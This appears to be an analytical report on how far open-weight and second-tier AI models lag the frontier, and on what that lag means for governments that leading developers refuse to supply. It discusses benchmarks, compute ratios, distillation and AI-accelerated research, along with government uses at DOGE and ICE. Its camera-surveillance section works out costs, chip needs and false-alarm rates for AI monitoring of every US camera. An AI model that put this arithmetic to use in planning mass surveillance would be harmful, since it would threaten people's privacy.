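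Epoch AI considers it plausible that open-weight developers train on public tests or tune their models for them, and warns that its index may understate the lag as a result. GPQA has also become too easy to separate the best models, so Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index in September. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, a hard public hacking test, against 57.2% for Mythos Preview. A difficult test can therefore reveal a wide gap even when developers have seen the questions.

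Amazon (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because both its tests cover software engineering. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on the public test, DeepSWE, 77.9% to 71.3%. Opus 5.5 won on held-out tasks from Amazon's own businesses, 85.3% to 58.6%. Amazon was promoting Ergo, which lost to Kimi on the public test and beat it on the held-out one, so the choice of tasks may favour Ergo. That can't explain why Opus 5.5 lost to Kimi on the public test but did so much better on the held-out one.

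Even on the held-out tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-5.5, which had come out about six months before Kimi's weights did. So Kimi was perhaps no more than six months behind, but it scored 27 percentage points below Opus 5.5.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index and based 60% of it on private questions or answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Opus 5.5 scored 58. Private questions account for only part of the wider gap, because the new version also has harder and longer tasks.

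Moonshot hadn't released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights at the time. The best downloadable models were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, which both scored 32, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, scored 36. Until Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, a government that needed a downloadable model was 26 points behind the leader.

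The lag also tends to be longer on tasks that take many steps than on single questions. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, then Moonshot's newest model. It scored 89.3% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, just below GPT-5's 89.8%, and it beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on GPQA. But on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks that a model works through with tools, it scored 40.0%, while GPT-5 scored 73.5%. Opus 4, which was by then more than five months old, scored 46.9%.

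Long documents can cause similar trouble. Mozilla reports a test in which models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens (words or parts of words). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of the facts and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41%. For an agency that wants to search large case files, that result is more relevant than a general index.

The lag may be longer in everyday work than on any benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 might score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combination of tests, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work. They attribute this partly to the software Anthropic has built around its models. The LessWrong analysts suspect that closed developers also learn more from business customers and care less about benchmark scores. They offer this as speculation, but it fits the held-out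 results. For sorting documents or answering self-contained questions, the lag is probably about three or four months. For long work without supervision, six to ten months seems a safer assumption.

The lag also depends on the date of the count. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model had not changed. Developers are most likely to advertise the lag on release day, which is the most flattering figure.

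All these counts start from public releases, but a developer may have had an equally capable model for months before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Every public figure is therefore a lower bound on the lag behind the best models in existence. The extra lag matters to a government only if the refusing developer would have given it the unreleased model.

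### Is the lag shrinking?

Estimates of the lag vary widely, even for a single advance. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. Raschka counts 130 days until DeepSeek's R1 caught up. Cloutier and colleagues, using their own selection of tests, count eight and a half months, until DeepSeek released an improved R1 in May 2025. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that no open model had matched the advance after 11 months on WeirdML, a held-out set of unusual machine-learning problems.

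Cloutier and colleagues believe that open-weight models are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that the time open-weight models take to match an era's first leading closed model halves with each era. In the latest era, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But the latest halving depends on starting the era with Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to pass it, well over half of the 8.5 months they took in the previous era. The trend also rests on only three eras, which were chosen in hindsight.

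In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) drew a straight line through the lags on the Artificial Analysis index since the summer of 2024. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found a lag of 93 days.

Kimi K3 also led some observers to declare the race over when Moonshot released it in July. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who argued that K3 had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months. K3 beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two recent American models, on Artificial Analysis' tests, but Raschka puts it 95 days behind at launch. In CAISI's preliminary comparison of American and Chinese models as of K3's release, the estimate of K3's hacking ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on a single benchmark.

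Other evidence suggests that the lag is not shrinking. The LessWrong analysts find that it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and held-out tests. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. Raschka's figures for leading open-weight releases since 2024 mostly fall between two and six months at launch, with no steady trend. A government planning around the next willing supplier's model would do better to expect a similar lag than parity.

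### What a lag means in task length

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, uses the term time horizon for the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. If the frontier's horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) in L months. A follower that lags by L months therefore has a shorter horizon, and

frontier horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(L/d).

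Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that followers lag by 4.4 months and that the task horizon of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the frontier can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the followers can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If the best closed model has a 12-hour horizon, the follower's is just under seven hours, slightly less than the eight hours in Mozilla's summary. Mozilla calls its calculation simplified.

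The same formula works for the other estimates of the lag. For comparison, the last column assumes faster progress, with the horizon doubling every three months.

| Lag | Length ratio, d = 5.5 months | Follower's horizon if the frontier's is 12 hours | Length ratio, d = 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 | 8.2 hours | 2.0 |
| 4.4 months | 1.7 | 6.9 hours | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 2.1 | 5.6 hours | 4.0 |
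| 8 months | 2.7 | 4.4 hours | 6.3 |
| 10 months | 3.5 | 3.4 hours | 10.1 |

A lag that stays the same in months can therefore mean a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. The formula also works only for tasks like METR's, which are mostly in software, so it doesn't imply that a model three months behind can read only two-thirds as many intercepted letters.

Mozilla also finds that the horizon of open-weight models doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the gap of 0.8 doublings would shrink by 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 doublings per month, and open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. Doubleword's forecast used the same kind of extrapolation.

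### Companies in the second tier

A government that wants a contract and technical support would probably approach a company before downloading a model. The candidates below the leading developers are hard to rank against each other because their latest scores come from different indexes. In the notes to a public gallery of models, Raschka (2026) warns against mixing even versions of the same index, since the tests change along with the models. Each row of the table therefore has its own closed model for comparison.

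| Company | Model | Score | Closed model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | 61 on the old Intelligence Index | Claude Opus 5: 63 |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 155.1 on Epoch AI's index | GPT-5.4 Pro: 157.7 |
| Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | 323 on the Progress Index | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4, November 2026 | 26 on the new Intelligence Index | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |

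A supplier's standing can change within a single round of contract talks. In August, xAI was hardly behind the frontier. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) placed the company level with OpenAI and behind only Anthropic. Grok 4.6 scored five points higher than a version little more than a month older. By late October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on the new index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50, so no xAI model on the index scored above 50.

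Meta's Muse Spark was about two months behind when it came out on 8 April. Two closed models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, had reached its level on Epoch AI's index on 5 February. Meta's downloadable model, Muse Spark Open, is much weaker. It solved 28.1% of Amazon's held-out tasks, compared with 65.4% for Ergo. The company's consent could therefore still matter to a government even though one of Meta's models is free to download.

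Amazon and Mistral have put their leading models' weights online, so a government can use them whether or not the company wants it as a customer. The results of Amazon's model, Ergo, vary widely from test to test. It beat every other open-weight model on Amazon's held-out tasks, but according to EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026), it ranked fourth among open models and 32nd overall on an index of agent tasks. On the public test Terminal-Bench Science, Ergo scored 21.3% in Amazon's own runs, while GPT-6 Astra scored 67.9%.

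Mistral is further behind. Raschka breaks its score down into 40.6 for knowledge work and 13.0 for science, so a ministry that wanted help with paperwork would lose less by relying on Mistral than a weapons laboratory would. In both of Amazon's software tests, Mistral Large 4 scored within two points of Opus 4.8, a closed model of the previous generation.

Microsoft is different because the Pentagon counts it as an infrastructure company. When its cloud runs another developer's model, the lag is that developer's, and that developer decides whether to refuse.

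### Whose models a government will trust

The usual estimates of how far open-weight models lag assume that a government will accept Chinese models. When the LessWrong analysts counted only Chinese open-weight models, their results hardly changed going back to July 2024, so Chinese developers have led in open weights for most of that time.

An agency may have good reasons to rule out their models. In 2025, CAISI warned that the security flaws and censorship of DeepSeek's models might endanger American national security. But the risk varies with the model and the job. In CAISI's tests, publicly known attacks never hijacked GLM-5.2 while it worked as an agent. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the testers asked in Chinese, but with 7% in English. The risk is therefore greater for an agency that reads Chinese newspapers than for one that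 processes American tax forms.

Excluding Chinese models roughly doubles the lag. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Ergo 177. At Mozilla's doubling time, frontier models can handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as Kimi can and 2.1 times as long as Ergo can. Before Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, the agency would have had to accept an American model that scored lower than Ergo.

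A general index may exaggerate how much an agency would lose on some jobs by staying with American models. On Amazon's held-out software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 58.6%, so an agency with similar work might lose nothing. It would need to test the models on its own tasks, because Amazon's results could reflect what Amazon trained Ergo to do.

The doubling also matters only when every suitable closed American developer refuses. If one agrees that is as close to the frontier as xAI was in August or Meta was in April, the agency is at most about two months behind and doesn't need an open-weight model. A European government that trusts neither American nor Chinese developers doesn't have that option. Its most obvious choice is Mistral Large 4, which scores less than half as high as Opus 5.5 on the new Intelligence Index.

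## What keeps the gap short, and what could widen it?

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Companies with far less money still match its models within months. They can do this because knowledge of how to build a model spreads, the computing needed to build one keeps falling, and they can learn from models that others have finished. If these advantages shrank, willing suppliers would fall further behind, and others' refusal to supply a government would hold it back for longer.

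### Methods and people

Leading developers used to publish much of what they learned. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, contrast OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, which described the model's architecture, data and algorithms, with its 2023 paper on GPT-4, which left almost all of that out. They argue that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, when the methods leak, or when a rival discovers them independently.

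A rival may not need many details of how a frontier model works to catch up. OpenAI's o1-preview showed that long reasoning before an answer was worthwhile, and DeepSeek's R1 soon followed. DeepSeek published R1's weights and a paper on its training, which helped other developers.

Anthropic evidently believes that such knowledge is valuable. It let METR study its research in autumn 2026 but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers.

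Hiring probably helps American suppliers more than Chinese ones. A researcher who leaves Anthropic for another American company brings a good deal of knowledge, regardless of their contract. Dan Wang observes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that higher pay and better access to computing draw many Chinese researchers to American labs.

### Why falling training costs help leaders too

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe training as a conversion of money into performance. If a developer invests i dollars, its model's performance is

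p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h gives the amount of computing the money buys and f_a gives the performance that this computing yields. Both improve over time, because chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

A given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys more performance each year, so the leaders move ahead as well (the performance effect). A rich laboratory gets a new ability first, a medium-sized company gets it later, and eventually an individual can afford it, but by then the laboratory has something better.

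A rough extension of their model gives the lag in months. Suppose the leaders train with r times as much computing as the followers, training becomes g times more efficient each year for everybody, and both groups multiply their computing by h each year. The followers reach the leaders' present level once this growth has made up for the factor r, so

L = 12 × ln r / ln(gh).

Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given capability falls about sixfold each year, so g is about 6. Suppose h is 3, roughly the factor by which OpenAI's spending on computing grows each year. If the leaders have nine times as much computing as the followers, the followers are about nine months behind and stay that far behind as long as the ratio holds. Doubling the ratio adds only about three months.

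The leaders' extra performance matters little where a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which software has done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. Followers can catch up completely on such tasks, but even a small lead can matter a lot in competitive tasks such as trading or litigation.

The basic model assumes constant budgets, equal access to better methods, and developers who use only AI models they trained themselves. In practice, leaders raise their budgets faster and keep methods secret, which lengthens the lag. Followers shorten it by using other companies' AI models.

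### Cheaper models to run

The cost of running a model determines how widely a government can use it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could get 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004. At those prices, a hundred million questions would cost $30 million with o3 and $40,000 with Luna.

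The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 66% a quarter at first and 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium until competitors arrive. At the initial rate, the price drops to about a quarter of the original after four months, so a government that has to wait for a follower to catch up would pay less.

The 13-fold figure is an average over a few tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that prices may also be low because investors cover the developers' losses. A government that runs a model on its own computers doesn't get that subsidy.

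OpenAI makes both o3 and Luna, so the cheapest model at a given level may come from the company that refuses. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models threaten the leaders less than they seem to, because the leaders' models also get cheaper at any given level. That is a good argument about ordinary customers, but a government that OpenAI has turned down can't buy Luna at any price, so even an expensive open model may be its best option.

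In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip were at most a year behind the frontier. A copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki puts the lag at six to twelve months for a single chip that cost less than $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real work might be somewhat longer, since developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. Mozilla found that the best single-chip models score far below the leaders, which is another reason for caution about the estimate.

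### Distillation

A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. This gives the follower some of the benefit of the leader's expensive training for the price of the queries.

On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among them. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using it to build competing models. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

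It is hard to tell how much of the catching up comes from distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) cites an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Each side has a reason to favor its own account. The second seems more plausible because the other channels are strong, but neither comes with figures.

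Distilled models can do well on hard problems if those problems resemble the training examples. The 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a mid-sized Qwen model trained on R1's outputs solved 72.6% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

Imitating a stronger model helps less on unfamiliar tasks. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters judged the models' answers about as good as ChatGPT's, but imitation closed little or none of the gap on tasks that the training answers barely covered. Those models are old and small, and today's followers combine distillation with extensive training of their own.

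Recent Chinese models' weaker results on held-out tests fit this pattern, although tuning for public tests could also explain them. An agency therefore has more reason to be wary of using a distilled model for an unusual task, such as reading a criminal network's private slang, than for ordinary translation.

Distillation can also transfer capabilities from a refusing developer to a willing supplier. If a company turns down an intelligence agency but still sells access to the public, a competitor can use that access to train a model and supply it to the agency. The company can make this harder by closing accounts that send suspicious queries, or by releasing its model later, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't reach.

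### Open releases

Open releases give other developers a better starting point. A company that cannot afford to train a frontier model can download the best open-weight model, add its own data and sell the result to a government.

Developers depend on a few companies to publish the weights of strong models they can build on. Until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, for example, other developers had to start from much weaker models. More companies could decide to keep their best weights private, as Meta does.

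A legal ban on open release would limit this channel, but a US ban wouldn't apply to the Chinese developers who lead in open weights or recall models people have already downloaded.

### The computing gap

Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

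Cottier and Bye based the estimate on satellite pictures. The number and size of the cooling units on a building show roughly how much heat it can get rid of, and so how much power its computers can use. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which of its chips were probably inside. The estimated range is wide, equivalent to 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the upper end is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's computing power.

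The difference in computing power will not disappear soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three-fold to nine-fold.

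Chinese developers have sources of chips besides Huawei. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. American export policy could also increase the supply. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exports of three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

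For the countries as a whole, Wang puts the American advantage at about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, at nine to one. The lag formula shows roughly how much these ratios matter. The table assumes training becomes six times more efficient each year.

| Comparison | Ratio | Lag if nobody adds computing | Lag if everybody triples it each year |
|---|---|---|---|
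| US and China, lower estimate | 7 | 13 months | 8 months |
| US and China, higher estimate | 9 | 15 months | 9 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 18 months | 11 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output | 25 | 22 months | 13 months |

None of these ratios measures the computing used to train comparable models, which is what the formula requires. Much of the American total serves customers, and several competing companies share the rest. Most of the lags in the table are longer than the three to ten months that testers find. Either the ratio for training is smaller than the ratio of national totals, or distillation and borrowed methods make up for part of the gap in computing.

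The table also shows that a rise in the ratio from 7 to 25 would put the followers only about five months further behind. Export controls can lengthen the wait for a given ability, but on these assumptions they would need an enormous effect on computing to add a year.

### Stronger models that stay inside the company

Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest models can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to use future frontier models only internally. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

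If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, the lag behind the public frontier could fall to zero while the lag behind the best existing models grew. A newspaper might then report that open models had caught up, when they had only matched the products on sale. With nothing better available to distil or study, the followers would have to find the next improvements themselves.

A government would notice the change only if the leading AI developers offered it their internal models. If the developers allowed those models for other work but refused the government's purpose, the government would have a much better tool for the permitted work than for the refused purpose. If the developers offered their internal models to nobody, every government would have to use public models, and a willing supplier that matched those would be as good as any other supplier available to them.

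### When AI speeds up the leaders' research

Developers can also use a strong internal model to build its successor. METR spent 11 weeks examining whether this was happening at Anthropic. It reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing resources and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

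The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. Including models from other laboratories lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors, or the higher figure may be partly an accident of Anthropic's own results. The public can see less of the acceleration than METR could. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue for one jump and otherwise steady progress.

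For a follower, the effect depends on whether it speeds up too. Suppose it starts six months behind, and the frontier's pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year on Epoch AI's index. The lower rate is the one that Epoch AI measured for the period since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A year later, the follower could be in any of these positions:

| What the follower does | Lag after a year | Gap in ability after a year |
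|---|---|---|
| Speeds up at once, as much as the leaders | 3 months | 7 points |
| Stays six months behind | 6 months | 14 points |
| Continues at its old pace | 9 months | 21 points |

If the frontier starts advancing twice as fast and the supplier's lag in months stays the same, the gap in ability doubles. Measured by the length of tasks models can complete, halving the frontier's doubling time squares the ratio between leaders and followers. A government that wants a model to run a long operation by itself would therefore give up the most capability by using the willing supplier.

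This can take a while to show up in the measured lag. In the last row of the table, the follower is still exactly six months behind after half a year, even though the gap in ability has doubled, because until then it is only passing levels that the leaders reached before they sped up. The lag then starts to grow by half a month every month. Six months of steady lag figures would therefore not show that followers were keeping up.

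Followers also have AI assistance, and can use the leaders' public models for much of their programming, but they probably benefit less than the leaders do. Parrack argues that computing power increasingly turns into research speed, because a developer with more of it can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Pilz and colleagues raised the same possibility in 2023. In addition, only the leaders can use their unreleased models.

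Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up from AI, at least until recently. Its October report, described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), found this even though AI wrote most of the company's production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of ability had risen steadily, and the company attributed Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more computing and organisational investment.

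A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed by AI's contribution. In an interview reported in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and he may have meant only the newest models. But Google's October finding is no longer a safe guide to what Google or the other leading developers will do in 2027.

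### Will the gap close, hold or widen?

Forecasts that the gap will close, such as those by Doubleword and by Cloutier and colleagues, mostly extend past trends, and Doubleword's has already failed. A large change in export policy would be a better reason to expect the gap to close, because it would directly reduce the computing ratio.

The access and performance effects suggest a roughly constant lag as long as that ratio holds and good methods continue to spread. This view best fits Raschka's figures, which show no steady trend since 2024, and it doesn't require predicting a breakthrough.

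Parrack expects the American advantage in computing to become an advantage in research speed, which would widen the gap. METR lends this some support, having found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Followers could stay only a few months behind through 2027 and still end up with models that do much less of the hardest work than frontier models do.

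A wider gap between American and Chinese developers would mainly hurt governments that rely on open-weight models. A shortage of chips is unlikely to hold back a supplier such as xAI, whose owner, SpaceX, also owns Colossus 2.

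## Which tasks can run on older models?

A government's existing models don't get worse when the leading developers pull further ahead. An agency that can already do a job with a model from 2024 can go on doing it, even if developers refuse to supply a newer one. Models like these can already do many of the jobs that worry critics of government AI. But they may do those jobs unreliably, which a newer model can help with, and a job may be illegal whichever model does it.

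### Watching a country's cameras

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast, estimated in March 2026 that AI could watch every surveillance camera in America for about $30 billion a year. He assumed 100 million cameras, one frame from each every 10 seconds, 1,000 tokens per frame and a price of $0.10 per million tokens. The cameras would produce about 315 trillion frames a year, or 315 quadrillion tokens, which would cost about $31.5 billion to process.

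The arithmetic is right, and the camera count is plausible, since estimates for 2018 were already around 70 million. But the result depends heavily on the other assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| One frame a second | $315 billion |
| Simple software skips the 90% of frames in which nothing moves | $3.2 billion |
| The model also writes 50 tokens about each frame, at four times the input price | $37.8 billion |
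| A better model costs $5 per million tokens | $1.6 trillion |

No government would pay $1.6 trillion a year to use a strong model for this. It would choose a cheap, weak one even if every company were willing to sell it a strong one, so refusals by the leading developers would make little difference. The weak model will probably get cheaper too. If its price fell 13-fold in a year, the rate Roodman and Bye measured, the bill would drop from $31.5 billion to $2.4 billion. But their tests covered mathematics, science and games, not video.

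Chips are a more serious obstacle than price for most countries. The cameras would send 10 million frames, or 10 billion tokens, every second. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion operations per token, and an H100 chip might process 25,000 tokens a second in practice. The programme would need about 400,000 H100s running all year. By Cottier and Bye's figures, that is about a third of the capacity of Colossus 2 and five times that of Huawei's Horinger site.

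One frame every 10 seconds is enough to count the people in a square or notice a parked lorry, but it is too slow for much else. Someone walking at a normal pace moves about 14 metres between frames, and a car in town can travel more than 100. A thousand tokens also cover only a fairly small image, which may not contain enough detail for even a better model to make out distant faces and number plates.

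False alarms would be a problem even for a very accurate model, because it would process so many frames. The last column of the table assumes that a person needs 10 seconds to dismiss each alarm and works an eight-hour shift.

| Share of harmless frames that the model flags | False alarms per day | Reviewers needed per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 86.4 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 864,000 | 300 |
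| 1 in 100 million | 8,640 | 3 |

Suppose the cameras record 1,000 real incidents a day and the model catches all of them. Even if it wrongly flags only one frame in a million, about 99.9% of its alarms will be false. Many alarms would be repeats, such as the same shop dummy flagged every 10 seconds, and simple software could suppress those.

The government could also have a stronger model check whatever the weak one flags. If the weak model flags one frame in 10,000, checking those frames at $5 per million tokens would add only about $160 million a year. A refusal would have some effect here, because the government would have to use the best checker that a willing supplier offers, and a worse checker would send more innocent people's pictures to the police.

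To identify the people in a scene, rather than just describe it, a government needs face recognition, an older and more specialised technology that has its own errors. Tech Policy Press recounts how an app used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) misidentified the same woman twice during a raid. ICE has claimed that the app's results are "definitive" on a person's immigration status.

Patel's estimate also leaves out the cost of getting the pictures. Many cameras belong to shops and other private owners, so the government would need their consent, a court order or a new law to get the pictures before it could use any model to analyze them.

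### Sorting people and papers

Text is much cheaper to process than video. According to Complex Systems' *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, banks send about 4 million reports of suspicious activity each year to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, and FinCEN reads almost none of them. If each report came to 2,000 tokens, a model could read them all for $800 at Patel's price. Even at $5 per million tokens, the cost would be $40,000. An agency could afford to use the best model available, but almost any model could do a first sort.

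In early 2025, DOGE staff used Meta's Llama 2, which was then about 18 months old, to classify replies to the "Fork in the Road" email, which offered federal workers deferred resignation. beSpacific's *DOGE Used a Meta AI Model to Review Emails From Federal Workers* reproduces part of a Wired report on this. Mezha's *DOGE used Meta AI instead of Grok to analyze government officials' letters* adds that staff ran the model locally and sent no data over the internet. They did not use Grok, although Elon Musk, who led DOGE, also owned the company that makes it.

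The task was easy. Workers could accept the offer by replying with the single word "resign", so an ordinary text search would have found many of the acceptances.

Reviewing the veterans' contracts was much harder. ProPublica published the instructions that DOGE's engineer, Sahil Lavingia, gave the model, and they help show which errors came from using an older model. His tool read only the opening pages of each contract. OpenAI had models that could take over 50 times as much text, so a newer one could have read most contracts in full. It might also have made fewer mistakes about their value.

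But the model didn't need to work out the contracts' values, because accurate figures were already in public databases. Lavingia also instructed it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but he didn't explain what a hospital needs to care for patients, so the model flagged internet service. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, after failing to find any information about the contract. A better model might have reported that it lacked the information. More than 500 of the flags were based on the claim that the department could provide the service itself, which even a better model couldn't have determined.

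According to ProPublica, every clarification the engineers made to the tool in response to an earlier error addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Since they were correcting only for missed contracts, a more capable model might simply have found more to cancel.

The tool was still good enough to use. Lavingia told ProPublica that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand within the 30 days the president's order allowed. The reporters found at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had since cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Nobody outside the department can tell whether the tool caused those cancellations. ProPublica reported that Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts in all, dozens more than earlier official lists had shown.

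Processing immigration tips is another sorting task. *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory, describes a Palantir tool that ICE has used since May 2025. A language model writes a short English summary of each tip and recommends a category from a fixed list. The entry doesn't name the models the tool uses, describing them only as "commercially available" and not further trained on agency data. The work closely resembles the classification tasks on which Hilbig found that laptop models did almost as well as commercial ones, so a refusal would probably hinder ICE very little.

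The same inventory does list the model behind an ICE tool that scores job applicants' résumés. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4, which was almost three years old when ICE started using the tool in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). NBC News had reported that an error in an AI résumé tool sent recruits to offices without training, but it is unclear whether this was the same tool.

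By July ICE had retired the résumé tool and a much older one, the Hurricane Score. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) explains that ICE had used the score since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely immigrants were to disappear while their cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that the score, which ICE used for about seven years, hadn't helped as intended.

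ELITE, another of ICE's Palantir tools, uses a language model only to find addresses in criminal records such as warrants, according to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*. The tool as a whole seems to do much more. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites internal ICE materials in which ELITE maps potential deportation targets, compiles files on them and rates how likely their addresses are to be current. Reporting and officers' sworn testimony indicate that ICE also uses it to find "target rich" areas.

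If both accounts are right, most of ELITE's power comes from joining databases. If a developer withdrew its language model, some addresses would take longer to find, and an open-weight model could probably replace the withdrawn one.

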